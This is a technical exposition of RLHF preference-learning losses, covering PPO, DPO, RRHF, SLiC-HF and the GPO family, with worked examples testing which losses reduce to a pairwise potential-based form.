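# RRHF, SLiC-HF and Other Ranking Losses, and How Far They Fit a Pairwise Potential-Based Form

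## The standard RLHF pipeline and its pairwise alternative

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of which responses are better. The standard version ends with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a lot of memory and is hard to tune. In the spring of 2023, several groups published simpler ways to use the same judgments. Two of these, RRHF and SLiC-HF, train the model on ranked responses by raising its probability of better responses above its probability of worse ones, and they add an ordinary imitation term. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also trains on comparisons, but its loss can be derived from the RLHF objective in a few lines of algebra.

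### Log-probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these token probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

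The policy π is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is their product, 0.1, and its log-probability is the sum of their logs, −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. Each token adds a term that is zero or negative, so longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities regardless of quality.

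Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model, which only continues text, to imitate given responses. The loss for a prompt x and response y is −log π(y | x), and lowering it makes each token of the response more probable given the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the loss excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to answer users' questions rather than predict them.

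Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern that most later work follows. To build InstructGPT, they started from OpenAI's GPT-3, ran SFT on human-written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on human rankings, and ran PPO against that reward model. SFT alone supplies a response to copy but no information about what to avoid. In summarisation, the reference texts often come from web documents of uneven quality, and *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model trained only to imitate can be no better than its references allow.

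### The reward model

People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write a good one. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked their labellers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They then removed the SFT model's final layer and trained the model to output a single number r(x, y), the reward for prompt x and response y.

The Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers to the human choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ as

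P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Training maximises the probability of the choices that the labellers actually made. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

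−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) = log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

This is the logistic loss. It is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the preferred response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. It never reaches zero, so increasing the preferred response's lead always lowers it further. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt and processed those pairs together, because shuffling them into one large dataset made the reward model overfit within a single pass.

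The loss contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it, even if that amount varies from prompt to prompt. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by hand, and chose it so that the labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average. The reward model also gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent preferences in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, count this replacement of pairwise preferences with pointwise rewards as one of the two approximations RLHF relies on. The other is that the reward model stays accurate on responses unlike those it has seen.

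The preference data are noisy. Labellers on the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers whose data they were trained on with about 72% accuracy.

### PPO step by step

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced PPO for general reinforcement learning, with tests on simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, each token is an action, and the episode ends when the response is complete.

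1. The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model gives each finished response its number.
3. The training code subtracts a penalty for drift. At every token it compares the policy's log-probability with that of the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model, and deducts β times the difference.
4. A further network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect from the tokens so far. Subtracting this baseline leaves the advantage, which is positive for tokens that led to a better result than expected and negative for the rest.
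5. The policy's weights change so that tokens with positive advantage become more probable and those with negative advantage less so, within a limit. After several passes over the batch the policy generates new responses and the round starts again.

The limit in step 5 is PPO's particular contribution. Let q be the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and A its advantage. PPO maximises

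min(q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

with ε typically 0.2, where "clip" cuts q off at the two bounds. For a token with positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the token is 1.2 times as probable as before, so there is nothing to gain from pushing further on the same sample. For a negative advantage the gain stops at 0.8. The minimum ensures that a move in the wrong direction still costs its full amount. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored each variant on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor any other penalty the average was −0.39, mostly because training went badly wrong on one task.

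Clipping restrains the policy relative to its own state a few updates ago, and many small permitted steps can still carry it a long way. The penalty in step 3 measures the whole distance from the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log-ratio in that penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)], with y sampled from π

where π₀ is the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

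PPO thus needs four models at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) give this and the number of settings to tune as their reasons for seeking a simpler method. Zhao and colleagues raise the same objection in general terms. The value and reward networks can be as large as the policy and usually stay in memory, so the largest policy that fits on the same hardware is much smaller. Sampling inside the training loop also slows every step. PPO does not always need four times the policy's memory, though. InstructGPT's reward models had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, and some implementations make the value model a small extra output on the policy. The memory requirement was still a serious obstacle for a group with a handful of GPUs in early 2023.

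### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Leaving aside how PPO gets there, the goal of the last stage is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

with responses y sampled from π. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. This KL-regularised objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

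where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for r turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term does not depend on the policy π. The second is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the optimal policy. It is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. If there are only two possible responses, equally probable under the reference model and with rewards that differ by 1, the optimal policy gives the better one a probability of 73% when β = 1 and more than 99.99% when β = 0.1.

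Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that for learning from comparisons nobody has to. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, both responses answer the same prompt, and so β log Z(x) appears twice and cancels. Putting the rearranged reward into the logistic loss, with the policy in training in place of π⋆, gives the DPO loss:

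−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

This is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by β times the log-ratio of policy to reference model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of y⁺ by 5 and lowers that of y⁻ by 5, the implied reward gap is 1 and the implied probability that y⁺ is preferred is 73%. The update pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, with the largest weight on pairs the policy still ranks in the wrong order. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the model could degenerate without that weight. DPO needs the policy and the reference model but no separate reward or value model, and it does no sampling during training.

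As Azar and colleagues restate the original result, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward minimises the logistic loss. They also found that if y⁺ always beats y⁻, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives y⁻ a probability of zero no matter how large β is. In a dataset with one comparison per pair, the preferred response always wins, even where people would split 80 to 20. They argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less because in practice the reward model underfits and never reaches those infinite values.

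### Dates, best-of-n and off-policy data

RRHF and SLiC-HF both adapted ranking losses from earlier work on text generation, much of it on summarisation, and neither started from the KL-regularised objective. DPO is now the standard point of comparison for both, but RRHF came first, in April 2023, and DPO and SLiC-HF followed in May. Lambert recalls that no clearly influential model used DPO until the autumn of 2023, when Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 got good results with a lower learning rate. He describes current training recipes as combining SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and says methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out" despite the extra infrastructure.

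A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. With eight independent samples, there is a 57% chance that at least one falls in the top tenth of what the model can produce. This method requires n generations for every query. A developer can instead do the sampling once, collect the winning responses and train the model on them. Yuan and colleagues present RRHF as a way to get the benefit of best-of-n through training rather than repeated sampling at inference.

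The methods also differ in where their responses come from. PPO trains the policy on responses it has just generated. Off-policy data are responses that the current policy did not generate, such as human-written answers, another model's output, or samples from an earlier version of the policy. They are easy to reuse, and Zhao and colleagues trained SLiC-HF on comparisons that other researchers had collected for different models. But such responses may be quite unlike anything the policy would generate, and training on them may then teach it little about its typical mistakes. DPO takes pairs from a fixed dataset, so even pairs that were originally sampled from the policy become off-policy once its weights change.

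### The question of form

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the logistic function in the derivation of DPO with a general convex function f and keeps the rest, so the loss on a pair is f applied to the difference of the two β-scaled log-ratios. The policy that minimises this loss is still the KL-regularised optimum, but for the reward function that minimises f on reward differences. DPO is the case where f is the logistic loss. IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed against overfitting, uses a squared loss. Tang and colleagues list SLiC as the case where f is the hinge loss, which falls linearly until it reaches zero at a threshold and stays there. They add that the original SLiC also has a supervised component, which they do not discuss.

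The equivalence with RLHF holds for a loss that compares two responses only through the difference of their scores, where each score depends on the prompt and one response alone (a potential, in the terms defined below). The ranking terms in RRHF and SLiC-HF appear to have this form, but their imitation terms do not. Some related methods use weights or whole-set comparisons that may not have it either, so each part of a method has to be checked separately. If a method has this form and its scores are DPO's log-ratios, it has an implied reward function and a known optimum. Otherwise, this argument does not establish equivalence with RLHF. The method may still work well, but the case for it has to come from its own gradients and from experiments.

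## What makes an objective pairwise and potential-based

A pairwise potential-based objective gives each response a score of its own and compares two responses by subtracting one score from the other. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the loss is

L = Σ w(x) · f(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻))

where the sum runs over all pairs in the training data. The score s(x, y) is the potential. It can depend on the prompt, the response y and the models involved, but not on the rival response. The difference between the two potentials is the margin. The function f, which turns a margin into a loss, is the same for every pair. The weight w(x) can differ from one prompt to the next but not between pairs that share a prompt.

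DPO has this form. Its potential is β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], its f is the logistic loss, and every weight is 1. The ordinary reward-model loss also has this form, with the reward as the potential. InstructGPT's version averages the loss over each prompt's pairs, so each pair has a weight of 1/6 when the prompt has four ranked responses and 1/36 when it has nine.

The word "potential" comes from physics and vector calculus, where each point is assigned a number, such as a height or a voltage, and only the differences between these numbers matter. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) includes a table that matches the score function of a ranking problem to the potential function of vector calculus. "Potential-based objective" describes this structure and is not an established name for a class of losses. It is also unrelated to potential-based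 reward shaping, a reinforcement-learning technique that adds the change in a potential between successive states to the reward.

### Margins, losses and penalties

Researchers use the word "additive" for several properties of these losses. Suppose responses A, B and C have potentials of 5, 3 and 0. The margin is 2 for A over B, 3 for B over C, and 5 for A over C, so the margins add along the chain. The logistic losses at those margins are 0.127, 0.049 and 0.007, which do not add, since the loss for A over C is far smaller than the sum of the other two.

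The total loss is still a sum over pairs, here 0.18. Any loss that handles each pair separately has this form, whether or not it is based on a potential.

A score can also include several penalties. A developer might start from a base score u and subtract λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ measure two faults in a response and λ₁ and λ₂ are their weights. *Opal* (Gaikwad, 2025), a single-author preprint on when preference losses are equivalent, gives an example in which the preferred response's base score is 0.50 higher than the other's. The preferred response has 0.20 more of one fault, with a weight of 0.5, and 0.10 less of another, with a weight of 0.1. The margin becomes 0.50 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.41. Each penalty depends on only one response, so the margin is still a difference of two potentials.

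### The cycle test

A formula may compare two responses without mentioning any potential, and one then has to work out whether a potential exists. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 3, a potential forces A to lead C by exactly 5, because

s(A) − s(C) = [s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)]

The margins around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A are 2, 3 and −5, which sum to zero. If the formula instead gave A a lead of 4 over C, no set of scores could reproduce all three margins.

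Passing this test for every three responses also guarantees that a potential exists. Let m(a, b) be the margin of a over b, with m(b, a) = −m(a, b). Fix any response c as a baseline, and let s(y) = m(y, c) be the score of each response y. Then s(a) − s(b) = m(a, c) + m(c, b) = m(a, b), so s is a potential.

Jiang and colleagues use the same idea to find the best overall ranking when data fail the test. They choose the scores whose differences best fit the observed margins by least squares, and use the residual to judge how far to trust the ranking. With margins of 2, 3 and 4, the sum round the cycle is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. The best fit spreads this discrepancy evenly, giving margins of 1.67, 2.67 and 4.33, where the first two sum to the third apart from rounding.

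Checking triangles can also fail to detect inconsistency when some comparisons are missing. Suppose people compare four responses only in a ring, and each leads the next by 1. There is no triangle to check, yet the margins around the ring sum to 4 instead of 0. This matters for collected data, but checking triangles is enough for a loss formula because it applies to any two responses to a prompt.

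The cycle test is stricter than transitivity, which requires only that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. If A beats B by 2, B beats C by 3 and A beats C by 4, the margins are transitive but have no potential. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows how this affects Elo, the chess rating system, in practice. Elo predicts results from rating differences, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts preferences from reward differences.

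In their example, player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with the same probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. With γ = 0.55 and δ = 0.95, the log-odds for player 1 over player 2 and for player 2 over player 3 add up to about 3.1, so a rating model that matched both would have player 1 beat player 3 about 96% of the time. The true figure is 55%. If everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo ranks players by total wins. Over one game against each opponent, player 2 averages 1.40 wins and player 1 averages 1.10, so Elo rates player 2 higher even though player 1 beats player 2 55% of the time.

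The test applies to the margins in the loss, not to the labels in the data. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, DPO trained on those three comparisons still has a potential-based loss, but it can't satisfy all three. The margins must sum to zero, and because the logistic loss is convex, the total loss is lowest when each margin is zero, at 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08. DPO then keeps the relative probabilities of the three responses the same as in the reference model.

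### The shift test

A potential-based loss, like the reward-model loss, does not change when every score for a prompt rises by the same amount. Potentials of 105, 103 and 100 give the same margins as 5, 3 and 0.

A term that depends on the level of a single score fails this test. For example, the SFT loss on a response with log-probability −2.30 is 2.30, and it drops to 1.30 if the log-probability rises by 1. The test treats scores as numbers that can take any value, even though a real policy could not raise all its log-probabilities by 1, because its probabilities must sum to 1.

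A loss can pass the shift test without being pairwise. It may depend only on score differences but still combine three or more responses in one expression that does not split into pairs.

### A weak sense and a strong sense

A loss is weakly potential-based if its margins are differences in some per-response score. It is strongly potential-based if that score is also the reward implied by the KL-regularised problem, β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

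The allowance for a shift comes from the theory behind DPO. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective, because the shift multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which normalisation cancels. Under mild assumptions, each class of equivalent rewards contains one that equals β times the log-ratio of some policy to the reference model. DPO can therefore write the reward in terms of the policy without ruling out any Bradley-Terry preferences.

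If two responses are equally probable under the reference model, β = 1, and their rewards are 1 and 0, the optimal policy assigns them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Their log-ratios are then log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62, which are the original rewards minus 0.62.

SimPO, a later method without a reference model, has the form only in the weak sense. Its potential is β times the response's average log-probability per token, or β log π(y | x) / |y|, where |y| is the response's length. SimPO subtracts a constant γ from the margin and applies the logistic loss. Since γ is the same for every pair, it can count as part of f. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, fit SimPO into a general framework alongside DPO and IPO, but they note that the reference model it would need there is not a valid probability distribution. SimPO's scores are consistent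 across comparisons, but that alone does not make its best policy the solution of an RLHF problem.

### The GPO family

Tang and colleagues propose GPO, a generalised family that keeps DPO's potential and lets f vary. They assume that f is convex and has a negative slope at zero. If the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, the margin starts at zero, so the slope condition ensures that the loss initially falls as the margin increases in favour of the preferred response.

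Tang and colleagues derive the GPO losses by treating reward modelling as binary classification, in which a model predicts which of two responses a person preferred. The prediction could be any function of the two responses together. The GPO losses use a difference of two rewards because RLHF maximises a reward, which assumes that a single number can describe each response. Tang and colleagues say that in general one should train a model of preferences between pairs, and that maximising a reward is imperfect when people's preferences do not rank all responses in a single order.

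The functions they list differ most in how they treat pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Here m is the margin, including the factor β:

| Loss | f(m) | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 | DPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | SLiC, ranking part |
| Squared | (m − 1)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | IPO |
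| Exponential | exp(−m) | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | none listed |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none listed |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + exp(m))² | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.01 | none listed |

The Savage loss isn't convex, because it levels off at 1 for badly misordered pairs, although Tang and colleagues list it with the convex losses. Their equivalence with the KL-regularised problem doesn't need convexity, because it follows from replacing a reward difference with a log-ratio difference, which works for any f. All six losses therefore have the pairwise potential-based form in the strong sense when they use DPO's potential.

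The squared loss penalises a margin that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount. In IPO, as Azar and colleagues define it, the target for the difference between the two log-ratios is 1/(2τ), where τ sets the strength of regularisation. The target is 5 when τ = 0.1 and 0.5 when τ = 1.

The derivation of IPO also relies on the potential form. The ideal target for a pair depends on how often people would prefer each response to a typical alternative, but a dataset with one label per pair does not contain those rates. Azar and colleagues prove that a label of 1 or 0 can replace this target, changing the loss only by a constant. The proof works because the margin splits into one term for each response, so each term can be averaged separately over the responses paired with it.

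The cDPO variant, which Sun and colleagues include in their comparison, assumes that each label is correct with probability c. Its loss is c times the logistic loss at m plus (1 − c) times the logistic loss at −m. This is still a single function of the margin, and when c = 0.9 it is lowest at a margin of 2.2.

Sun and colleagues' own method, RPO, sets a different target for each pair. It trains the policy to reproduce the reward gap given by a separate reward model, so a slightly better response gets a smaller lead than a much better one. If the loss is half the squared difference between the policy's gap and the target gap, the reward can be included in the potential by subtracting each response's scaled reward from its log-ratio score. The loss is then half the square of the new margin.

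RPO's other distance is a KL divergence between the win probabilities that the two gaps imply, and it can't be written as a function of the difference between the gaps alone. When the policy's gap exceeds the target by 1, the loss is 0.12 if the target is 0 and 0.04 if the target is 2.

### Gaikwad's conditions

Gaikwad builds preference losses from a base score, usually the response's log-probability, by subtracting penalties from the score and multiplying the margin by positive weights. A reference adjustment Δref can also shift the margin. Collecting all these pieces gives a normal form:

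M = [s⋆(x, y⁺) − s⋆(x, y⁻) − Δref] · w⋆(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where s⋆ is the base score minus all the penalties and w⋆ is the product of the weights. Gaikwad states that a loss reduces to this form if and only if the reference adjustment is fixed, the penalties simply add, and the weights do not depend on intermediate margins.

The normal form is broader than the definition of a pairwise potential-based objective, because w⋆ can vary from pair to pair. Suppose three responses have potentials of 4, 2 and 0. If the first and second have a pair weight of 1, and the second and third have a pair weight of 0.5, the margins passed to the loss are 2 and 1, even though the difference in potential is 2 for both pairs. A fixed weight outside f is less of a problem. Doubling a pair's loss has the same effect as listing the pair twice, and the link between reward and optimal policy still holds if the reward loss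 has the same weights. The definition excludes such weights because they make a pair's loss depend on something other than its potentials.

Taken literally, the condition on the reference is too strict. Gaikwad's counterexample has two prompts with the same raw gap of 0.20 but reference adjustments of +0.50 and −0.50. The margins are −0.30 and +0.70, and no single fixed adjustment produces both. But ordinary DPO can produce these numbers. If the raw gap is the difference in the policy's log-probabilities, the adjustment is the difference in the reference model's log-probabilities, which varies between pairs. DPO still fits the form because this adjustment is a difference of per-response scores, which DPO includes in the potential. An adjustment that depends on the prompt but can't be written as such a difference does break the form, because f would have to change with the prompt.

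A weight that depends only on the final margin can merge into f, because the weight times the margin is still a function of the margin. A weight that depends on an intermediate margin, before a penalty is applied, brings a further gap into the loss. In Gaikwad's example, the raw gap is 0.40 and a penalty lowers it to −0.40. The weight is 0.5 for non-negative gaps and 2 for negative ones. The preprint reports that the order of operations flips the preference, from a margin of +0.20 to one of −0.80, but the +0.20 leaves out the penalty. Applying the 0.5 weight to the penalized gap gives −0.20, so the order changes the size of the margin but not its sign, because both weights are positive.

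### Gated penalties

Gaikwad's condition that penalties simply add is meant to exclude gates, which switch a penalty on or off. The preprint's example has two faults, φ₁ and φ₂, and the second counts only when the first is absent:

Φ = φ₁ + φ₂ if φ₁ = 0, and Φ = φ₁ otherwise

For example, φ₁ could count factual errors and φ₂ surplus sentences, and a developer could penalise length only in error-free responses. A response with faults (1, 10) then has a penalty of 1, because the gate is off and its surplus sentences don't count. A response with faults (0, 1) has the same penalty with the gate on.

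Gaikwad tries to match these penalties with an ungated sum aφ₁ + bφ₂. The response with (φ₁, φ₂) = (0, 1) requires b = 1. The response with (1, 10) then requires a + 10 = 1, so a = −9. A negative a would reward factual errors, which the preprint rules out by requiring non-negative coefficients.

The argument works without that requirement if one adds a response with faults (1, 0). Its gated penalty is 1, so a would have to be both 1 and −9. If the loss depends only on margins, the argument also needs a faultless response (0, 0), with a penalty of 0. Otherwise all three penalties are equal and cancel from every margin, so an ungated sum with a = b = 0 would have the same effect. The margins against the faultless response force a = 1 and b = 1, which would give the response (1, 10) a penalty of 11 instead of 1.

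So no ungated sum can replace the gate, which breaks additivity over penalties. The objective still has a pairwise potential-based form, because Φ depends only on the faults of one response. The potential is s = u − Φ, where u is the base score. For example, responses with base scores of 6, 4 and 5 and faults (1, 10), (0, 1) and (0, 4) have penalties of 1, 1 and 4, so their potentials are 5, 3 and 1. The margins are 2, 2 and 4, which pass the cycle test because 2 + 2 = 4.

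A gate breaks the form when its condition depends on other responses. Suppose A, B and C have base scores of 5, 3 and 0 and lengths of 300, 200 and 100 words, and a developer subtracts 1 from the score of any response more than twice as long as the one it is compared with. A still leads B by 2 and B still leads C by 3, but A's lead over C falls from 5 to 4. The penalty on A depends on which response it is compared with, so no single score for A fits both of its comparisons. The same problem can arise when a method adjusts a response's reward using the other responses in its group, as the reinforcement-learning method GRPO does.

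## How RRHF trains on ranked responses

RRHF ("Rank Responses to align Human Feedback") collects several responses to the same prompt, ranks them by quality, and trains the policy to give higher-ranked responses higher probabilities. Yuan and colleagues implemented it by adding about 30 lines to ordinary SFT code. If the responses already have rewards, training needs only the policy in memory.

### The loss

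For each prompt x, a developer gathers k responses y₁ … yₖ. They can come from the model about to be trained, from other models such as ChatGPT, or from people. Poor responses are useful too, because the method needs something to rank below the good ones. A reward model or a human annotator gives each response a reward rᵢ, and the policy then gives it a separate score:

pᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x) / |yᵢ|

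where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens. This is the length-normalised log-probability, or the average log-probability per token. Without the division, longer responses would lose most comparisons simply because they are longer. Suppose a 10-token response has a probability of 0.5 at every token and a 40-token response has 0.6 at every token. Their total log-probabilities are −6.9 and −20.4, which favours the short one. Per token they are −0.69 and −0.51, which favours the long one.

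The normalised score does not measure how often the policy would produce a response. In this example the 40-token response has the higher p, yet the policy is about 700,000 times more likely to generate the 10-token one.

The ranking loss looks at every pair of responses and adds up the amounts by which worse responses lead better ones:

L_rank = Σ max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ), over all pairs with rᵢ < rⱼ

A pair in the right order contributes nothing, however narrow the lead. The imitation term is the SFT loss on the response with the highest reward:

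L_ft = −log π(y_best | x)

The RRHF loss is the unweighted sum L_rank + L_ft. With only one response per prompt, there are no pairs to rank, so RRHF reduces to SFT.

The rewards affect the loss only through their order. Rewards of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 give the same loss as rewards of 100, 3, 2.9 and 2.8. Yuan and colleagues argue that comparisons are easier to learn from than absolute reward values. Using comparisons also removes the need for PPO's value model, since each response is judged against the others instead of an estimated baseline. But a tiny difference in reward, which may be noise, counts as much as a huge one.

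### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four responses with these rewards and scores:

| Response | Reward | p | Push from the ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.2 | up, 2 |
| B | 1 | −0.9 | down, 1 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.5 | up, 1 |
| D | −1 | −1.1 | down, 2 |

Three of the six pairs are in the wrong order. B leads A by 0.3, D leads A by 0.1 and D leads C by 0.4, so the ranking loss is 0.8. For each misordered pair, the loss pushes the better response up and the worse response down with a force of 1, whatever the size of the gap. The loss pushes A up twice because A is the better response in two of these pairs, and it pushes D down twice because D is the worse response in two.

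Whether the loss raises or lowers a response's score depends on both the response's quality and how its score compares with the others. B is the second-best response, but its score goes down because it is higher than that of A, the best response. The loss raises C's score, even though C is worse than B, because D is worse still and scores higher than C. Once A's score passes B's, that pair stops contributing to the loss. The ranking loss is also zero if all four scores are equal, so it does not by itself require better responses to score higher.

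*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) brings the size of the rewards back into the loss by multiplying each pair's penalty by σ(rⱼ − rᵢ), the logistic function of the reward gap. This cuts the penalty by about half when the two rewards are almost equal and leaves it nearly unchanged when they are far apart. In the example, the weights are 0.73 for A and B, 0.95 for A and D, and 0.82 for C and D, and the ranking loss falls from 0.8 to 0.64.

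Lowering the probability of worse-ranked responses can harm the model, because a response that ranks low among good samples may still be reasonable text. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B on ranked solutions to school mathematics problems. Adding RRHF's ranking loss cut the model's accuracy from 20.8% to 7.5%, even though it became much better at scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones. When they blocked the gradient through the worse response, so that the loss could only raise the probability of the better one, accuracy rose to 25.5%.

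### The size of the imitation term

Response A has the highest reward, so the imitation term applies to it. If A has ten tokens, its total log-probability is 10 × −1.2 = −12, so the imitation term is 12, which is 15 times the ranking loss.

The size of the gradient matters more than the size of the loss. If training raises A's score by 0.01, the ranking loss falls by 0.02 and the imitation term falls by 0.10, because the imitation term sums over A's ten tokens while the score averages over them. The imitation term therefore supplies ten twelfths of the gradient that raises A's score. If the best of six responses had 100 tokens, the imitation term would contribute 100 to that gradient and the ranking loss at most 5, because the best response can trail at most five others.

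These figures use Yuan and colleagues' formula, which sums the imitation term over tokens. Deep-learning libraries often average cross-entropy over tokens by default. In the example, averaging would make the imitation term 1.2, and the ranking loss would then supply two thirds of the push on A. The relative weight of the two terms in an "unweighted" sum therefore depends on the implementation, and anyone reproducing the method needs to check which version they are running.

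In either version, the imitation term acts directly on only the top response, and only the ranking loss acts directly on the others.

### The summarisation loss behind RRHF

Yuan and colleagues adapted their ranking loss from *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on summarising news articles. Liu and colleagues had found that BART, a widely used summarisation model, was poor at ranking its own summaries by quality. They compared the best and worst of its candidate summaries, as measured by word overlap with a human-written reference, and BART gave the better one a higher probability only 54.8% of the time. Training with their loss raised this to 79.6%.

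Their loss on a pair of summaries is

max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + λ × difference in rank)

where f is the log-probability divided by a power of the length. The added margin means that the better summary has to lead by some distance, and by more when the two are further apart in the ranking. In the four-response example, with λ = 0.1 and the same scores, this loss would be 1.3 instead of 0.8.

RRHF drops the margin because, Yuan and colleagues say, they got good results without it and tuning λ takes time. They also fix the exponent on length at 1. RRHF trains the model to imitate the response with the highest reward, whereas Liu and colleagues always use the human-written reference.

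The two groups also weight ranking against imitation differently. Liu and colleagues got their best summaries when the ranking loss had 100 times the weight of the cross-entropy. Their main overlap score was 44.3 for BART, 46.0 with a weight of 1, 47.8 with a weight of 100 and 46.8 with a weight of 1,000. Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 10 and 100 in preliminary experiments and found that both made RRHF worse. The tasks, margins and imitation targets all differ, so the results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that the best weight has to be found for each application.

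Both groups trained with an imitation term alongside the ranking loss. Liu and colleagues report that a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer generate summaries and was useful only for scoring other models' output. The ranking loss depends only on an average over a whole response, so a model can satisfy it while assigning odd probabilities to individual tokens. The imitation term is a cross-entropy loss, which constrains each token prediction. Yuan and colleagues did not test RRHF without it.

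### Results on Anthropic's dialogue data

Yuan and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2023 on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people chose the better of two replies in a conversation. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, and Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had made by tuning LLaMA to follow instructions. They also made Alpaca-sft by fine-tuning Alpaca on the dataset's preferred replies.

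In the RRHF experiments, each prompt had six responses, four sampled from the starting model and two from the dataset, which gives 15 pairs to rank. A public reward model, trained on the same dataset, scored the responses. The sampling methods included beam search, which keeps the most probable partial responses at each step; diverse beam search, which also penalises candidates for resembling one another; and top-p sampling, which draws tokens at random from the more probable options.

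The average rewards on test prompts were as follows:

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF with diverse beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

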